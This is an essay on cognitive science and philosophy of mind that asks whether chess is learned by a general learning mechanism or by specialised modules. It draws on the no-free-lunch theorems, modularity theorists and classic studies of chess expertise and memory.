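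A general learner would have to get its knowledge of chess from experience, but a single lesson can apply to many positions. A beginner who loses a queen to a bishop may learn to check the diagonals before moving the queen, and can then dismiss bad moves in millions of positions that nobody has reached. Strong players search surprisingly few positions because of what they have learned.

However, there are too many possible lessons as well as too many possible moves. A beginner who loses a game could conclude that the mistake was to put the queen on a dark square, to move it on the ninth turn, or to play after lunch. The game is consistent with all of these. To learn anything useful from it, the beginner must already find some lessons more plausible than others.

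### What every learner has to assume

The no-free-lunch theorems make this point precise. David Wolpert proved the version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search and optimisation in 1997.

Suppose a teacher shows a learner ten chess positions and says which of the first eight are wins for White. The other two could turn out in four ways, and if all four are equally likely, any prediction about the ninth position will be right in exactly two. A learner who always predicts the opposite of what experience suggests will therefore do as well on average as one who studies the eight answers carefully. More generally, if the learner has seen m of n positions, the rest could turn out in 2^(n−m) ways, and each unseen position is a win for White in half of them.

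A learner can therefore do better than chance only if some possibilities are more likely than others and its expectations reflect this. Machine learning researchers call such expectations a bias, which they use as a neutral term. A learner with no bias could memorise the eight answers but could not learn anything about the other two positions.

The theorems apply to specialised learners as much as to general ones, so they don't prove that general learning is impossible. They average performance over every way the world could be, and in most of those worlds there is no pattern to learn. Averaged over all of them, a mechanism for recognising faces would do no better than guessing. Tooby and Cosmides write that a perfectly general system could know only what is true "of every situation in any conceivable universe", which would be almost useless. They are right about perfect generality, but a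 general learner only has to succeed in our universe.

The theorems also don't imply that a bias must be tied to a subject matter. A learner might expect similar cases to have similar outcomes, or try simple explanations before complicated ones. A learner with the first bias that sees White win several chess positions when a queen ahead will predict a win the next time White is a queen ahead. The same bias helps with judging whether a mushroom is safe or how a court will read a contract. It only helps if the learner compares cases in relevant respects, and learning which respects are relevant takes experience. A bias made for one subject can greatly reduce the experience needed, so specialised learners should be faster in their own subjects.

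Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, make a similar point about children. When the evidence available to children is too thin to explain what they learn, something else must be narrowing the possibilities, but it need not be an innate theory of the subject. Babies prefer to look at things that roughly resemble faces, and seem to find it rewarding. This preference is much too crude for recognising anybody, but it ensures that the child gets a lot of practice with faces, from which less specialised parts of the brain can learn. The order of development can also help, since a child who already knows the sounds of a language will find its grammar easier to learn. Woodward and Cowie conclude that there are many possibilities between a learner with no constraints and a mind full of innate theories.

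### General mechanisms with specialised knowledge

Samuels proposes one of these possibilities, the Library Model of Cognition. In this model, people are born with specialised stores of knowledge, for instance about physical objects or other people's minds, and general mechanisms use whichever stores are relevant to a problem. The model allows for modules in perception and language, but not in reasoning.

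Samuels uses the model to test two arguments that are easy to confuse. According to the optimality argument, specialised solutions work better than a compromise between different tasks, so selection should have produced many specialised mechanisms. According to the solvability argument, a mind with only general mechanisms could not have solved the problems our ancestors had to solve. The second claim is much stronger, because a general mechanism might be second best and still work.

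Samuels answers the optimality argument by pointing out that a "solution" can be a body of knowledge instead of a mechanism. If a problem calls for a special solution, selection might produce special information about it, which is then processed by a mechanism that also handles other problems. Samuels has some sympathy with biologists who doubt that evolution reliably produces the best design, but the reply doesn't depend on that doubt.

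The reply to the solvability argument depends on a distinction between two meanings of "domain-general". A mechanism might be general only in that it is not dedicated to one kind of problem, or it might also lack innate knowledge of any particular kind of problem. Cosmides and Tooby's reasons apply only to mechanisms that lack such knowledge. A general mechanism that could consult innate information about incest would not need to discover that incest is a mistake. It could also know Hamilton's rule innately, and innate knowledge could limit how many possibilities it had to consider.

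This seems to be a good reply, and it shows how hard it is to test the two views against each other. Adults with autism often have trouble recognizing that somebody else holds a false belief in tasks that require it, even if their IQ is in the normal range. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually lowers IQ considerably, often pass the simpler versions of these tasks. This could be because there is a module for understanding other minds, which is impaired in autism and largely intact in Williams syndrome. But the same would happen if general mechanisms used a store of knowledge about other minds, and autism damaged that store.

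Samuels discusses chess in a footnote, replying to an objection Carruthers made in comments on a draft. Carruthers objected that people understand one another too quickly for a general mechanism that has to work through so much information. Samuels answered that chess players also use a great deal of information quickly, and that it is "highly implausible" that they have modules for chess.

The Library Model doesn't fully explain how people learn chess, though. It explains how general mechanisms could reason well with knowledge people already have, but nobody is born with knowledge of chess, so some mechanism must build it from lessons and games. A supporter of the model could say that the general mechanisms do this too, but would then have to explain how, and couldn't rely on Samuels's replies to Cosmides and Tooby, because those depend on the knowledge being innate.

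A mechanism with access to a large store of knowledge also has to find the part that is relevant. This is called the frame problem, a term that originally referred to the narrower programming problem of specifying what an action leaves unchanged. Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, explain that checking every belief for relevance would take too long. Rules for picking out the relevant beliefs might help, but the mechanism would first have to pick out the relevant rules. Carruthers concludes that the mind must consist largely of encapsulated systems, each of which consults only a small part of what a person knows.

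Woodward and Cowie think that the frame problem is at least as bad for modules. Almost anything people know about someone might affect whether they decide to cooperate with them. If a group of encapsulated modules makes the decision, something must combine their results. A fixed order of modules could not suit every decision. A further module that weighed all the results and chose what to do would need access to so much information that it would amount to Fodor's central system and face the same frame problem. Woodward and Cowie admit that they can't explain how people overcome this problem either. Carruthers grants that human practical reasoning seems to have no specific limits, and suggests that language combines the modules' results.

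Chess is an easier case for a general mechanism, because the rules and the position on the board determine nearly everything relevant to a move. For the same reason, the ability to play chess is little evidence about whether such a mechanism could cope with open-ended decisions.

### Would specialised mechanisms have won?

Even if a general mechanism with specialised knowledge could have kept our ancestors alive, it might have lost out to a better design. Wheeler and Atkinson therefore set two tests for any theory of how the mind evolved. The proposed design must have been able to solve the problems our ancestors faced, and it must have outperformed the rival designs actually present in the population.

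They think a general mechanism might pass the first test, and give the example of Shakey, a robot from around 1970 that operated in a few rooms with blocks and wedges. It had built-in knowledge about this small world and planned its movements using methods from the General Problem Solver, an early program meant to apply to many kinds of problem. Shakey moved blocks to where its operators wanted them, but it was very slow, and the blocks stayed still while it planned.

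For the second test, Wheeler and Atkinson compare Shakey with robots that Rodney Brooks and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks's robots had separate layers of control for tasks such as avoiding obstacles and exploring. They moved around ordinary, changing surroundings in real time, and one collected soft-drink cans from around the laboratories. Wheeler and Atkinson cautiously infer that specialised mechanisms would have been faster and more robust, so selection would have favoured them.

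The comparison between Shakey and Brooks's robots is weak evidence, because Shakey had much older computers and the two designs differed in more than how specialised their parts were. Shakey built a detailed model of its surroundings and planned ahead, while Brooks's robots largely did neither. More importantly for chess, a general mechanism only has to outperform the alternatives that exist. Selection could have produced specialised mechanisms for finding food or avoiding snakes, but not for a problem that nobody had met before.

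Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) focus mainly on problems of that kind in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*. They agree that people could not have evolved with general mechanisms alone, and that modules are the best way to deal with stable, recurring problems. They think general mechanisms make more mistakes but can find solutions where evolution has provided none.

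They answer the problem of standards by arguing that motives can supply them. A hungry child can act in an enormous number of ways, but hunger narrows these to actions that might lead to food, and the child knows when one has worked because the hunger goes away. Evolution can therefore set the goal without fixing the means. The child might cry, copy somebody, remember what worked yesterday or make a plan. A wish for status or a sense of accomplishment could likewise motivate someone to learn chess, although the motive wouldn't help them find a good move.

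Chiappe and MacDonald also give examples of animals that solve unfamiliar problems. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. To get it, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot, and repeat this several times. Some ravens did so soon after seeing the problem, without gradual trial and error, and they left the string alone when it held rocks instead of meat. In other experiments, rats had to solve problems by combining separate things they had learned. Rats that did well at one such problem tended to do well at others, though simple learning tasks showed no such correlation. The rats are probably better evidence of a shared mechanism. Ravens already grasp things with their beaks and feet, so a defender of modules could say that Heinrich's birds had only combined existing abilities in a new order.

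How useful such abilities would have been depends on how much conditions changed. Chiappe and MacDonald cite pollen records from Europe, which show repeated, irregular shifts between forest and cold steppe over the past million years, some within decades. Woodward and Cowie also think that unstable climates and societies would have favoured people who could adjust during their own lifetimes. They deny that specialised mechanisms always work better than general ones, because which works better depends on how variable the environment is, how harmful different mistakes are, and how many resources it takes to build the mechanism.

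Suppose that a specialised mechanism finds food on 95 per cent of attempts in forest but only 20 per cent on steppe, while a general one succeeds 70 per cent of the time in either. If p is the proportion of time spent in forest, the specialised mechanism's average success rate is 0.2 + 0.75p, so the general one does better whenever p is below two-thirds. Adding a second mechanism specialised for the steppe would work better still, but it could evolve only if steppe conditions lasted long enough or recurred often enough.

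The numbers are invented, and the climate record shows only that flexibility would have been useful, not what form it took. A larger set of specialised learning mechanisms might also have helped people cope with a changing climate, since forest and steppe both contain plants, animals, distances and other people.

### How selection could favour an ability to handle novelty

It is also unclear how selection could favour a mechanism for solving novel problems. Selection builds complex mechanisms only when the conditions that make them useful recur over many generations, and a novel problem, by definition, has not occurred before. Chiappe and MacDonald try to avoid this difficulty by defining an adaptation more broadly, as an inherited trait that contributed to reproduction often enough, whether or not it was a response to recurring features of the environment.

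The psychologist Kenneth Koenigshofer rejects this in a 2017 paper whose title also begins *General intelligence*. He argues that if a trait helps "often enough", the conditions in which it helps must recur, so the new definition brings back the requirement it was meant to remove. He makes the same objection to Satoshi Kanazawa, who thinks general intelligence evolved because novel problems came up frequently.

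Koenigshofer is right that something has to recur, but it could be encounters with unfamiliar problems. The immune system can produce antibodies against microbes that none of our ancestors met. Each such microbe is new, but new microbes have been arriving for as long as there have been animals. Still, the unfamiliar problems must have something in common for a mechanism to exploit. Otherwise, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply, it would do no better than chance.

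Koenigshofer proposes that problems that differ in detail have abstract relations in common. Kanazawa had given the example of lightning that sets fire to a tree near a camp, and called it a non-recurrent problem because lightning never strikes the same place twice. Koenigshofer replies that the place is a detail. Fire spreads through dry brush wherever it starts, and water or earth puts it out, so somebody who has seen one fire can use what they learned when the next one comes. The details vary too much between generations for selection to act on them, but some abstract relations are always there: causes have effects, some events reliably go together, and similar things tend to behave in similar ways. In his view, selection built knowledge of these relations into the mind, and general intelligence consists of the mechanisms that use it.

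If he is right, people have the kind of bias that general learning requires, since none of these relations is specific to one subject. They hold in chess too. A player can notice that a king without pawns in front of it tends to be attacked, work out which move caused the trouble, and recognise a similar danger in another game. But Koenigshofer proposes how such mechanisms could have evolved, and offers no direct evidence that they did evolve this way.

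Koenigshofer calls these mechanisms specialisations because each evolved in response to one regular feature of the world. Wheeler and Atkinson use a crab's shell to show that such labels can be hard to apply. The shell protects the crab against predators that cut with pincers and predators that crush. One could call it a general solution to several problems or a special solution to one problem, being eaten, and they see no principled way to choose. The difficulty arises because they define a domain as an adaptive problem or a set of related ones. Koenigshofer's mechanisms are easier to classify if domains are subject matters, as Margolis and Laurence propose. A single mechanism that learned what causes what in cookery, medicine and chess, and treated them as different subjects, would then be a general learner, whatever it had evolved to do.

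## Could specialised mechanisms learn chess between them?

Natural selection may have produced a general learner, but people might still learn chess without one. Barrett and Kurzban suggest that systems for dealing with other people might help. Defenders of massive modularity have worked out parts of a fuller explanation, usually for skills other than chess.

### Old mechanisms, new inputs

Sperber introduced the distinction between proper and actual domains in 1994. In *Modularity and relevance* (2005), he explains it in terms of input conditions, the features something must have before a module will process it. These conditions pick out the proper domain only roughly, so a mask can set off a mechanism for recognising faces, and nonsense verse can set off one for understanding speech.

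Existing mechanisms might come to process chess positions in the same way. Suppose people have a mechanism for judging whether a predator can reach them. It might respond to anything that can move along a clear path towards something vulnerable, such as a rook facing a king across an empty board. But its judgements would also have to be correct. A mechanism that evolved for predators would presumably treat an obstacle in the path as protection, which works for rooks but not for knights, because knights jump over whatever is in the way. Sperber's distinction explains how an old mechanism could start processing chess positions, but the mechanism must also be able to learn if it is to explain how people get better at chess.

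### Modules that make modules

Sperber thinks most innate modules are learning mechanisms, and that they produce the modules people actually use. One of his examples is the rat, which develops an aversion to any food that seems to have made it ill. A rat with three such aversions may have one module with a list of three foods, or its learning module may have produced three tiny modules, one for each food. Sperber regards this as an empirical question. Three modules would be more likely if the aversions used different detection procedures or brain tissue, or if damage could remove one aversion and spare the others.

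These modules can be very small. *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (Sperber, 2001) calls its own proposal an "extremist thesis" because it includes modules the size of a single concept. An experienced chess player might then have a module for knight forks, which would respond whenever a knight could move to a square from which it would attack two valuable pieces at once. This would explain why strong players often see a fork immediately, without checking the knight's moves one by one.

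Reading is probably the best model for how such a module could develop. Like chess, it is too recent for natural selection to have built a mechanism for it, yet it uses the same small region on the left side of the brain in different people. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whom Sperber quotes, proposes that this region belongs to a system for recognising objects, and that it already did something close to what reading requires and was adaptable enough to specialise in letters and words. A chess player could learn to recognise pieces and their common arrangements through a similar process. It is less clear which old system would adapt to making plans.

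Barrett and Kurzban distinguish several ways in which a new skill could use an old module. The module might develop as it would have anyway, and the new task might just activate it. Practice might instead change the module, which would still do its old job. Or practice might cause a separate module to split off. In the first two cases, brain damage that destroyed the new skill should destroy the old one too, while in the third a person could lose either and keep the other.

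They apply the third possibility to grandmasters. If a chess module splits off from a system for negotiation or politics, great players need not be socially gifted. They might even be socially inept, if they spent their childhoods at the board instead of with other children. This is plausible, but it means no finding about grandmasters' social skills could count against the theory. Evidence that people can lose either skill without the other wouldn't help much to test the theory either, because a general learning ability could also produce a specialised skill.

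Barrett and Kurzban suggest that development might set aside a separate module when a person repeatedly meets a task whose instances have very similar cues. Neither condition is specific to a subject, so a single procedure that produced modules for chess, reading and driving whenever both held would be a general learner that made specialised products. They avoid this result by treating each new skill as an instance of an old one, so that the object-recognition system produces the reading module and a social system produces the chess module. Their explanation then works only if chess is an instance of some old skill or can be divided among several.

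*Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes a computer model, CogAct, that learned to classify chess openings, musical scores and literary texts using a single mechanism. The mechanism builds up familiar patterns, or chunks, from raw data, and the data did not state which subject it came from. One mechanism can evidently acquire specialised knowledge of very different subjects, although classifying openings is far easier than playing chess, and people may not learn as the model does.

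### Improvising with specialised parts

Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, agree that people can do things that no specialised mechanism could do alone. In their terms, a system has "dedicated intelligence" if it is well designed to solve a fixed set of problems, as a bat's sonar is. "Improvisational intelligence" is the ability to exploit conditions too local or too brief for evolution to have responded to. Their example is the !Kung San hunters of southern Africa, who tip their arrows with poison from the larvae of one local species of beetle. Most people have never seen this beetle, and many human groups don't use arrows, so selection can't have built a mechanism for the technique. By the same standard, learning chess requires improvisational intelligence.

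Selection depends on recurring conditions, so Cosmides and Tooby find it puzzling that improvisation is possible at all. They suspect that nobody can fully explain how evolved mechanisms could respond to what is special about a situation, though they offer some suggestions.

One way to get flexibility from specialised mechanisms is to bundle many of them together. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby trace this idea to the psychologist William James, who argued in 1890 that people are more flexible than other animals because they have *more* instincts. Several mechanisms can also describe the same thing in different ways. A man is a physical object, an animal, somebody's son and an agent with beliefs, and each description allows different inferences. A situation can therefore be a unique combination of familiar kinds of element. Cosmides and Tooby expect improvisation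 to stall when an element is of an unfamiliar kind. If so, beginners should have more trouble with the knight than with the rook, which moves in a straight line until something stops it. Many beginners do, but a general learner might also find the knight harder, because its rule is more complicated.

The most original suggestion concerns what Cosmides and Tooby call the scope problem, which is that information that is useful where it holds may be dangerous elsewhere. Somebody who learns that the mushrooms here are edible could die by assuming the same of the mushrooms three miles away. The mind therefore needs tags that record where, when or for whom a piece of information holds, and rules that prevent it from being used outside those limits. They call this system a scope syntax. It also handles beliefs about beliefs. If Bo wrongly thinks that his arrows are at the camp, his belief helps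 to predict where he will go, but not to find the arrows.

Lessons in chess need such tags too. "Jumping the knight there wins a rook" is true only when no enemy piece can capture the knight on its new square, and a beginner who remembers the lesson but forgets the condition will often lose the knight.

A scope syntax also lets people suppose something without believing it. Cosmides and Tooby imagine a hunter below a monkey in a tree that has a branch nearly touching a neighbouring tree. The monkey will escape by the branch if the hunter climbs the trunk, and down the trunk if he comes across by the branch. He then supposes that the branch isn't there, infers that the monkey would be trapped, and realises that he can break the branch before climbing. Until he breaks it, his conclusions about a tree without that branch stay separate from his beliefs about the actual tree. A chess player who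 thinks "if I go there, the king must move, and then I take the rook" is doing much the same thing.

### Analogy, inner speech and rehearsal

Pinker's version relies more on analogy. He takes expressions such as "prices went up" and "she was forced to resign" as a sign that people have extended old concepts of place, movement and force to abstract matters. By combining these concepts, they can think about things that none of their ancestors encountered. Chess players often talk this way too, saying that a rook controls a column of squares or that a strong move forces a reply. But the way people describe chess is weak evidence about how they learn it. Learners must also keep the parts of an analogy that hold and drop the rest. For example, a knight jumps over other pieces as an animal might jump over a log, but it can land only on certain squares. Pinker's account doesn't show that whatever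 makes these corrections is specialised.

In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers divides the problem of explaining human thought into how people combine ideas from different subjects, how they think of new ideas, and how they judge which of several explanations is best. He thinks Fodor made the problem look harder than it is by comparing ordinary thought with science, which many people carry on over years or centuries. A beginner at chess needs all three abilities on a small scale, to connect a piece's position with its value, think of moves that nobody has suggested, and work out why the last game went wrong.

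In *Author's Response*, Carruthers proposes that the language module builds sentences that join the outputs of other modules. Part of his evidence concerns the disoriented children who searched two opposite corners of a room and ignored its coloured wall. Adults normally search the correct corner, perhaps because they can combine the room's shape and the wall's colour in a phrase such as "left of the blue wall". Adults made the same mistake as the children when the psychologist Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had them repeat recorded speech during the task. However, experimenters have trained fish to use shape and colour together, so language can't be the only way to combine them.

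Carruthers adds that mental rehearsal lets modules that evolved to respond to actual events contribute to planning. When people imagine doing something, the image can activate the same modules that would respond if they saw it happen. The modules produce their usual conclusions, the person feels pleased or alarmed, and then either acts or imagines something else. A chess player might picture a knight on a new square, notice what it would attack, feel alarmed at the likely reply and imagine another move. Silent speech can help, but a player can also picture a move without words.

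### Learning a knight fork

These proposals are easier to judge if we follow a beginner through a single lesson. The teacher explains that a knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side, and that it may jump over other pieces. After some practice, the beginner, who is playing White, reaches a position we can describe by lettering the columns from a to h and numbering the rows from 1 to 8, as chess players do. White has a knight on d5, and Black has a king on e8 and a rook on a8. The square c7 is empty, and no black piece could capture a piece there.

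The knight jumps to c7, where it attacks the king and the rook. The rules require Black to deal with the attack on the king. A knight's attack can't be blocked, so the king has to move, and the knight then takes the rook. On the usual scale a rook is worth five points and a knight three, so even if Black later captures the knight in the corner, White comes out two points ahead.

| What the beginner does | Mechanism that might help | State of the evidence |
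|---|---|---|
| Understands the teacher's explanation | Language | Good evidence that language is partly specialised; its role here is obvious |
| Sees where the knight can land | Spatial relations | Good evidence for specialised spatial mechanisms; conjecture that they learn the knight's move |
| Treats the move as a rule | Reasoning about social rules | Disputed outside chess; conjecture within it |
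| Anticipates Black's reply | Understanding other minds | Some evidence for such a mechanism, though disputed; conjecture that it works on chess |
| Judges that a rook is worth more than a knight | Sense of number | Good evidence for the mechanism; conjecture that it helps here |
| Thinks through the whole sequence | Scope syntax, inner speech or rehearsal | People plainly can do this; conjecture that these mechanisms explain how |

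The assignment of chess rules to a mechanism for social rules is among the weakest. Its main support comes from experiments in which people check whether somebody has broken an if–then rule, such as one that gives employees a pension if they have worked for a certain time. Barrett and Kurzban report that people who took the worker's point of view looked for employers who withheld earned pensions, while people who took the employer's looked for workers who got unearned ones. Cosmides takes such results as evidence for a mechanism for catching cheats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social impairments, so the mechanism may not be a separate one. The rule for moving a knight also isn't an exchange, because nobody gives anything up to receive a benefit. A mechanism for catching cheats might help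 a player notice an illegal knight move, but only once the player knows how knights move.

A sense of number doesn't fit well either. According to Barrett and Kurzban, systems for judging the number of objects work on objects that the mind has already separated from one another. Such a system would find one rook and one knight. The beginner got the rook's value of five and the knight's value of three from the teacher, and these numbers summarise how useful the pieces tend to be.

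Reading the opponent's goals looks more promising, but the fork hardly requires it. White only has to see that every move Black can make leaves the rook open to capture. Understanding other minds may be more useful when a player sets a trap and has to guess whether a particular opponent will fall into it.

Spatial mechanisms are the best candidates, since they can presumably represent where the pieces are and which squares lie two across and one up. But a beginner may also learn that a knight can fork two pieces only if both stand on squares of the same colour, because a knight always lands on the opposite colour from the one it left. Players who know this can rule out many forks at a glance. In ordinary life, the colour of the ground doesn't determine where an animal can jump, so we wouldn't expect a mechanism that evolved to track movement to connect movement with colour. A mechanism that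 detects which things go together could find the connection, but it could also find connections in any other subject, so it would be hard to call it specialised.

Beginners can also learn that a knight fork is an example of something more general. A pawn can attack two pieces at once, and a queen can attack a piece while threatening checkmate elsewhere. These positions don't look alike, but in each one the opponent faces two threats and has only one move to answer them. A player who understands this has learned more than how the knight moves, and it isn't obvious which mechanism in the table would have learned it.

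### What sends a chess position to the right mechanisms?

Even if these assignments are roughly right, something must send the knight's path to the spatial mechanism and Black's reply to the mechanism for other minds. Fodor called this the input problem. He imagined a mind with one module for triangles and another for squares. Something has to send each module the right shapes, and because it must accept both triangles and squares, it is less specialised than either module. Another module could sort its inputs, but that module would have to be at least as broad. In a mind with modules for faces, food, language and space, the sorter would have to accept nearly everything.

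Barrett (2005), in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, replies that specialised devices don't need a sorter. A cell contains many enzymes in a common pool of molecules. Each enzyme has a site that fits certain molecules, so it acts only on those. It then returns the product to the pool, where other enzymes may work on it. Mental modules could likewise have access to a common pool of information and process only what fits them. Barrett and Kurzban similarly point out that light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, but nothing has to direct the light to the eyes.

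This is a good answer to Fodor's problem as he stated it. A learner's first encounter with chess is harder to explain in this way, because the position has to be in the pool in a suitable form. At first the position is an arrangement of carved objects on squares, and a mechanism for contests between people could not respond to it until something had described it in terms of threats and defences. Barrett allows one device to tag information, which changes how other devices treat it. A spatial device might tag the knight as an attacker and the rook as its target, but to do so correctly it would already need information about how knights attack, which is what the beginner is trying to learn. The teacher can say that the knight is attacking the rook, but the beginner has to identify the threats in the next position without the teacher.

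A mind made of modules also needs a way to settle which ones get to work when many have suitable inputs. In Sperber's example, a frog can have a fixed order, in which escaping from a predator takes priority over catching a fly. People have far too many modules for a fixed order, so he proposes that their modules compete for the brain's energy. He compares this to a market, and thinks it would work better than central control. In his proposal, energy tends to go to whatever yields the most new conclusions for the least effort, which he and the linguist Deirdre Wilson call relevance. He thinks the brain could do this using rough physical signs of effort and results, without a device that calculates relevance.

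In Sperber's main example, he is at a lecture in London and takes a long time to recognise his Paris dentist, in plain view in the second row. The face is a suitable input, but he isn't expecting it and is busy with other things. Chess players similarly overlook forks in plain view while absorbed in their own attacks. This fits his theory, though a general learner with limited attention would presumably overlook them too.

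### Is the combining machinery a general learner?

The shared machinery in these proposals seems able to handle almost anything. Cosmides and Tooby apply their scope syntax to edible nuts, to Othello's suspicions about his wife, and to a traveller wondering whether to hold an airline ticket between the teeth while picking up a baby. If this machinery also lets people learn chess, it may be a general learning ability, even if it isn't called one.

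Modularists can reasonably reply that a component may serve every subject without being a learner. Sperber accepts that working memory may be such a component, but he can't think of a plausible mental device that uses everything a person knows as its database. He thinks the mind as a whole has access to all this information, though no single part of it does. Cosmides and Tooby go further and allow "content-independent engines" within their bundle of specialised mechanisms. They think such engines would be weak on their own but useful when specialised mechanisms supply their content and limit the number of possibilities.

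But the scope syntax also revises the information it stores. The beginner supposes that a knight on c7 would win the rook, tries it, and finds that it does. In Cosmides and Tooby's theory, when experience confirms a supposition, the conclusions drawn from it can lose their tags and join the person's ordinary beliefs. A belief can also gain a tag if experience shows that it holds only under certain conditions. This is a procedure for forming conjectures, testing them and remembering the results, and none of it is specific to chess. Cosmides and Tooby would say that it couldn't begin without specialised mechanisms. They may be right, but a general learner could depend on specialised mechanisms for its materials and still be general.

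Modularists could instead hold that the shared machinery only presents information, and that all the learning takes place inside the modules. Rehearsing the fork would then improve how the spatial mechanism handles knights and perhaps how another mechanism values rooks, but no single mechanism would learn the fork as a whole. This is a real alternative to a general learner, but it makes the broader lesson about two threats and one reply hard to explain, because that lesson doesn't belong to any one module. Carruthers could say that players store the lesson as a sentence, and they may well do so. But many beginners can recite advice about forks and still walk into them, so remembering the sentence isn't enough.

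### How loose can "module" become?

Some modularists might accept general combining machinery, because they would count it as another module. In *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, Carruthers says that many modules deal with a particular class of contents, such as other people's mental states or the behaviour of physical objects, but that they don't have to. A module for practical reasoning could therefore take in beliefs and desires about any subject.

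Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, thinks that this sort of flexibility removes most of the theory's content. Wilson is criticising Carruthers's 2006 book *The Architecture of the Mind*, which drops speed, shallow outputs, innateness and encapsulation from Fodor's list. Wilson accepts that some of Fodor's features have to go because reasoning couldn't have them. But Carruthers drops others merely because some mental processes might lack them, and on that principle one could drop the whole list. Wilson calls the result "Clayton's modularity", after a non-alcoholic drink advertised in Australia in the 1980s as the drink to have when you're not having a drink. If a module is just a component, then the claim that the mind consists of modules means only that it has parts, which hardly anyone denies.

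Carruthers had anticipated the objection. He replied that the word "module" doesn't matter, because readers can judge his specific proposals about how the mind works whatever he calls the mind's components. He added that biologists and theorists of complex systems already use a similarly broad notion of modularity and find it useful. Wilson grants that the specific proposals are worth considering, but objects that Carruthers presents the book as a defence of massive modularity while declining to commit to one meaning of "module".

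Sperber is stricter. He agrees that calling every box in a psychologist's flow chart a module would be trivial, so he suggests that a module should also plausibly be a distinct adaptation with its own evolutionary history. In the later paper, he requires a module to be a distinct device in the brain, with its own history in the person's development. This definition allows for modules that people acquire through learning, and it gives critics a claim they can test. Barrett and Kurzban care less about whether a mechanism counts as a module than about what information it accepts and how it processes that information. A theory that specifies these can be wrong, for example if it predicts that some information will affect people's judgements and it doesn't.

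Carruthers's first reply is fair about chess, because the claim that a spatial mechanism learns how the knight moves is specific enough that it could be false, whatever one calls the mechanism. Wilson's criticism is stronger against the general thesis that the mind consists of modules. Carruthers's list of 22 distinctively human capacities includes capacities for music and for telling jokes, as well as an "indefinitely flexible capacity for practical reasoning". If a capacity that broad can be a module, so can a mechanism that learns chess, cookery and contract law.

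## What does a person learn in learning chess?

The mechanisms people use to learn chess have to produce what chess players end up knowing. Psychologists have studied this knowledge since the 1940s, mostly by comparing strong players with weak ones. Some have also written computer programs that acquire part of this knowledge, and they think the programs' learning procedure would work for almost any subject.

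### How strong players choose a move

In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot (1978) describes experiments in which players, from amateurs to some of the best in the world, thought aloud while choosing a move. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) explain in *Perception in Chess* that de Groot found no large difference between grandmasters and amateurs in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. The masters came up with good moves to analyse, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones.

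De Groot argued that masters have a large store of playing methods, each tied to a type of position. One master playing Black thought almost immediately of a modest pawn move at the edge of the board. When de Groot asked why, he answered, "The hanging position of the Rook gave me the idea". The white rook was under attack, and the pawn move attacked the knight defending it. De Groot thought the master knew this method from hundreds of similar cases.

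Some of these methods have names, such as the fork, and books teach them, but many others have no name, and players often can't say where they learned them. A master must therefore have learned a good deal by playing and studying games rather than from explanations.

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected in 1985 that de Groot had tested too few players to detect a difference in how far ahead they looked. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, compared 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels, who had up to 30 minutes to find a move in one of de Groot's positions. These are the averages, with a move by either side counting as one single move:

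| Elo rating | Positions considered | Single moves looked ahead | Different first moves considered | Minutes spent getting oriented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2200–2450 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 2000–2200 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 1800–2000 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 1600–1800 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Holding was partly right. Stronger players did look further ahead, by about 0.6 of a single move for every 200 rating points. But the differences in how many positions players considered could be due to chance, and the masters considered fewer first moves than anyone else. The masters seem to have ruled out most moves quickly and followed the rest further.

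Knowing more patterns may also help a player look further ahead, since a player who doesn't waste time on bad moves has more time for good ones. In another study that Gobet discusses, players rated around 2200 considered 52 positions on average, but international masters and grandmasters considered only 23. Masters also play well with very little time to think, which would be surprising if their skill were mainly in searching. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) returned to the question some 70 years after de Groot and also supports his overall conclusions.

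### Remembering a position

If masters know many patterns, they should be good at remembering positions that contain them. De Groot tested this with only four players, showing them a position for a few seconds and asking them to reconstruct it. The masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and the weaker players did much worse.

Chase and Simon tested even fewer: one master, one good club player and one beginner. Each looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, and then set up what they remembered. On average, the master placed 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters rearranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

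The master's score of 16 was well below that of de Groot's masters, perhaps because some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine quieter positions the master got 81 per cent of the pieces right, the club player 49 per cent and the beginner 33 per cent. The master recognised four of these nine positions, but remembered them hardly any better than the other five. So memory for particular games doesn't seem to explain the result.

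Chase and Simon concluded that masters have ordinary short-term memories but fill them with larger units, or chunks. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, someone who remembers 20 pieces must be storing about four per chunk. To identify the chunks, they timed players' pauses between placing pieces and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. Pieces within a chunk tended to be the same colour, adjacent and defending each other. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks included a chain of pawns, a castled king (one that has moved towards the corner, usually behind a row of pawns) or a cluster of pieces of the same colour.

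The theory predicted that stronger players would remember larger chunks, but about the same number of them. The master's chunks were larger, with an average of 3.8 pieces in the first chunk against 2.4 for the beginner. But the master also remembered more chunks, averaging 7.7 per position against 5.7 for the club player and 5.3 for the beginner. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or might be working out where some of the pieces ought to be.

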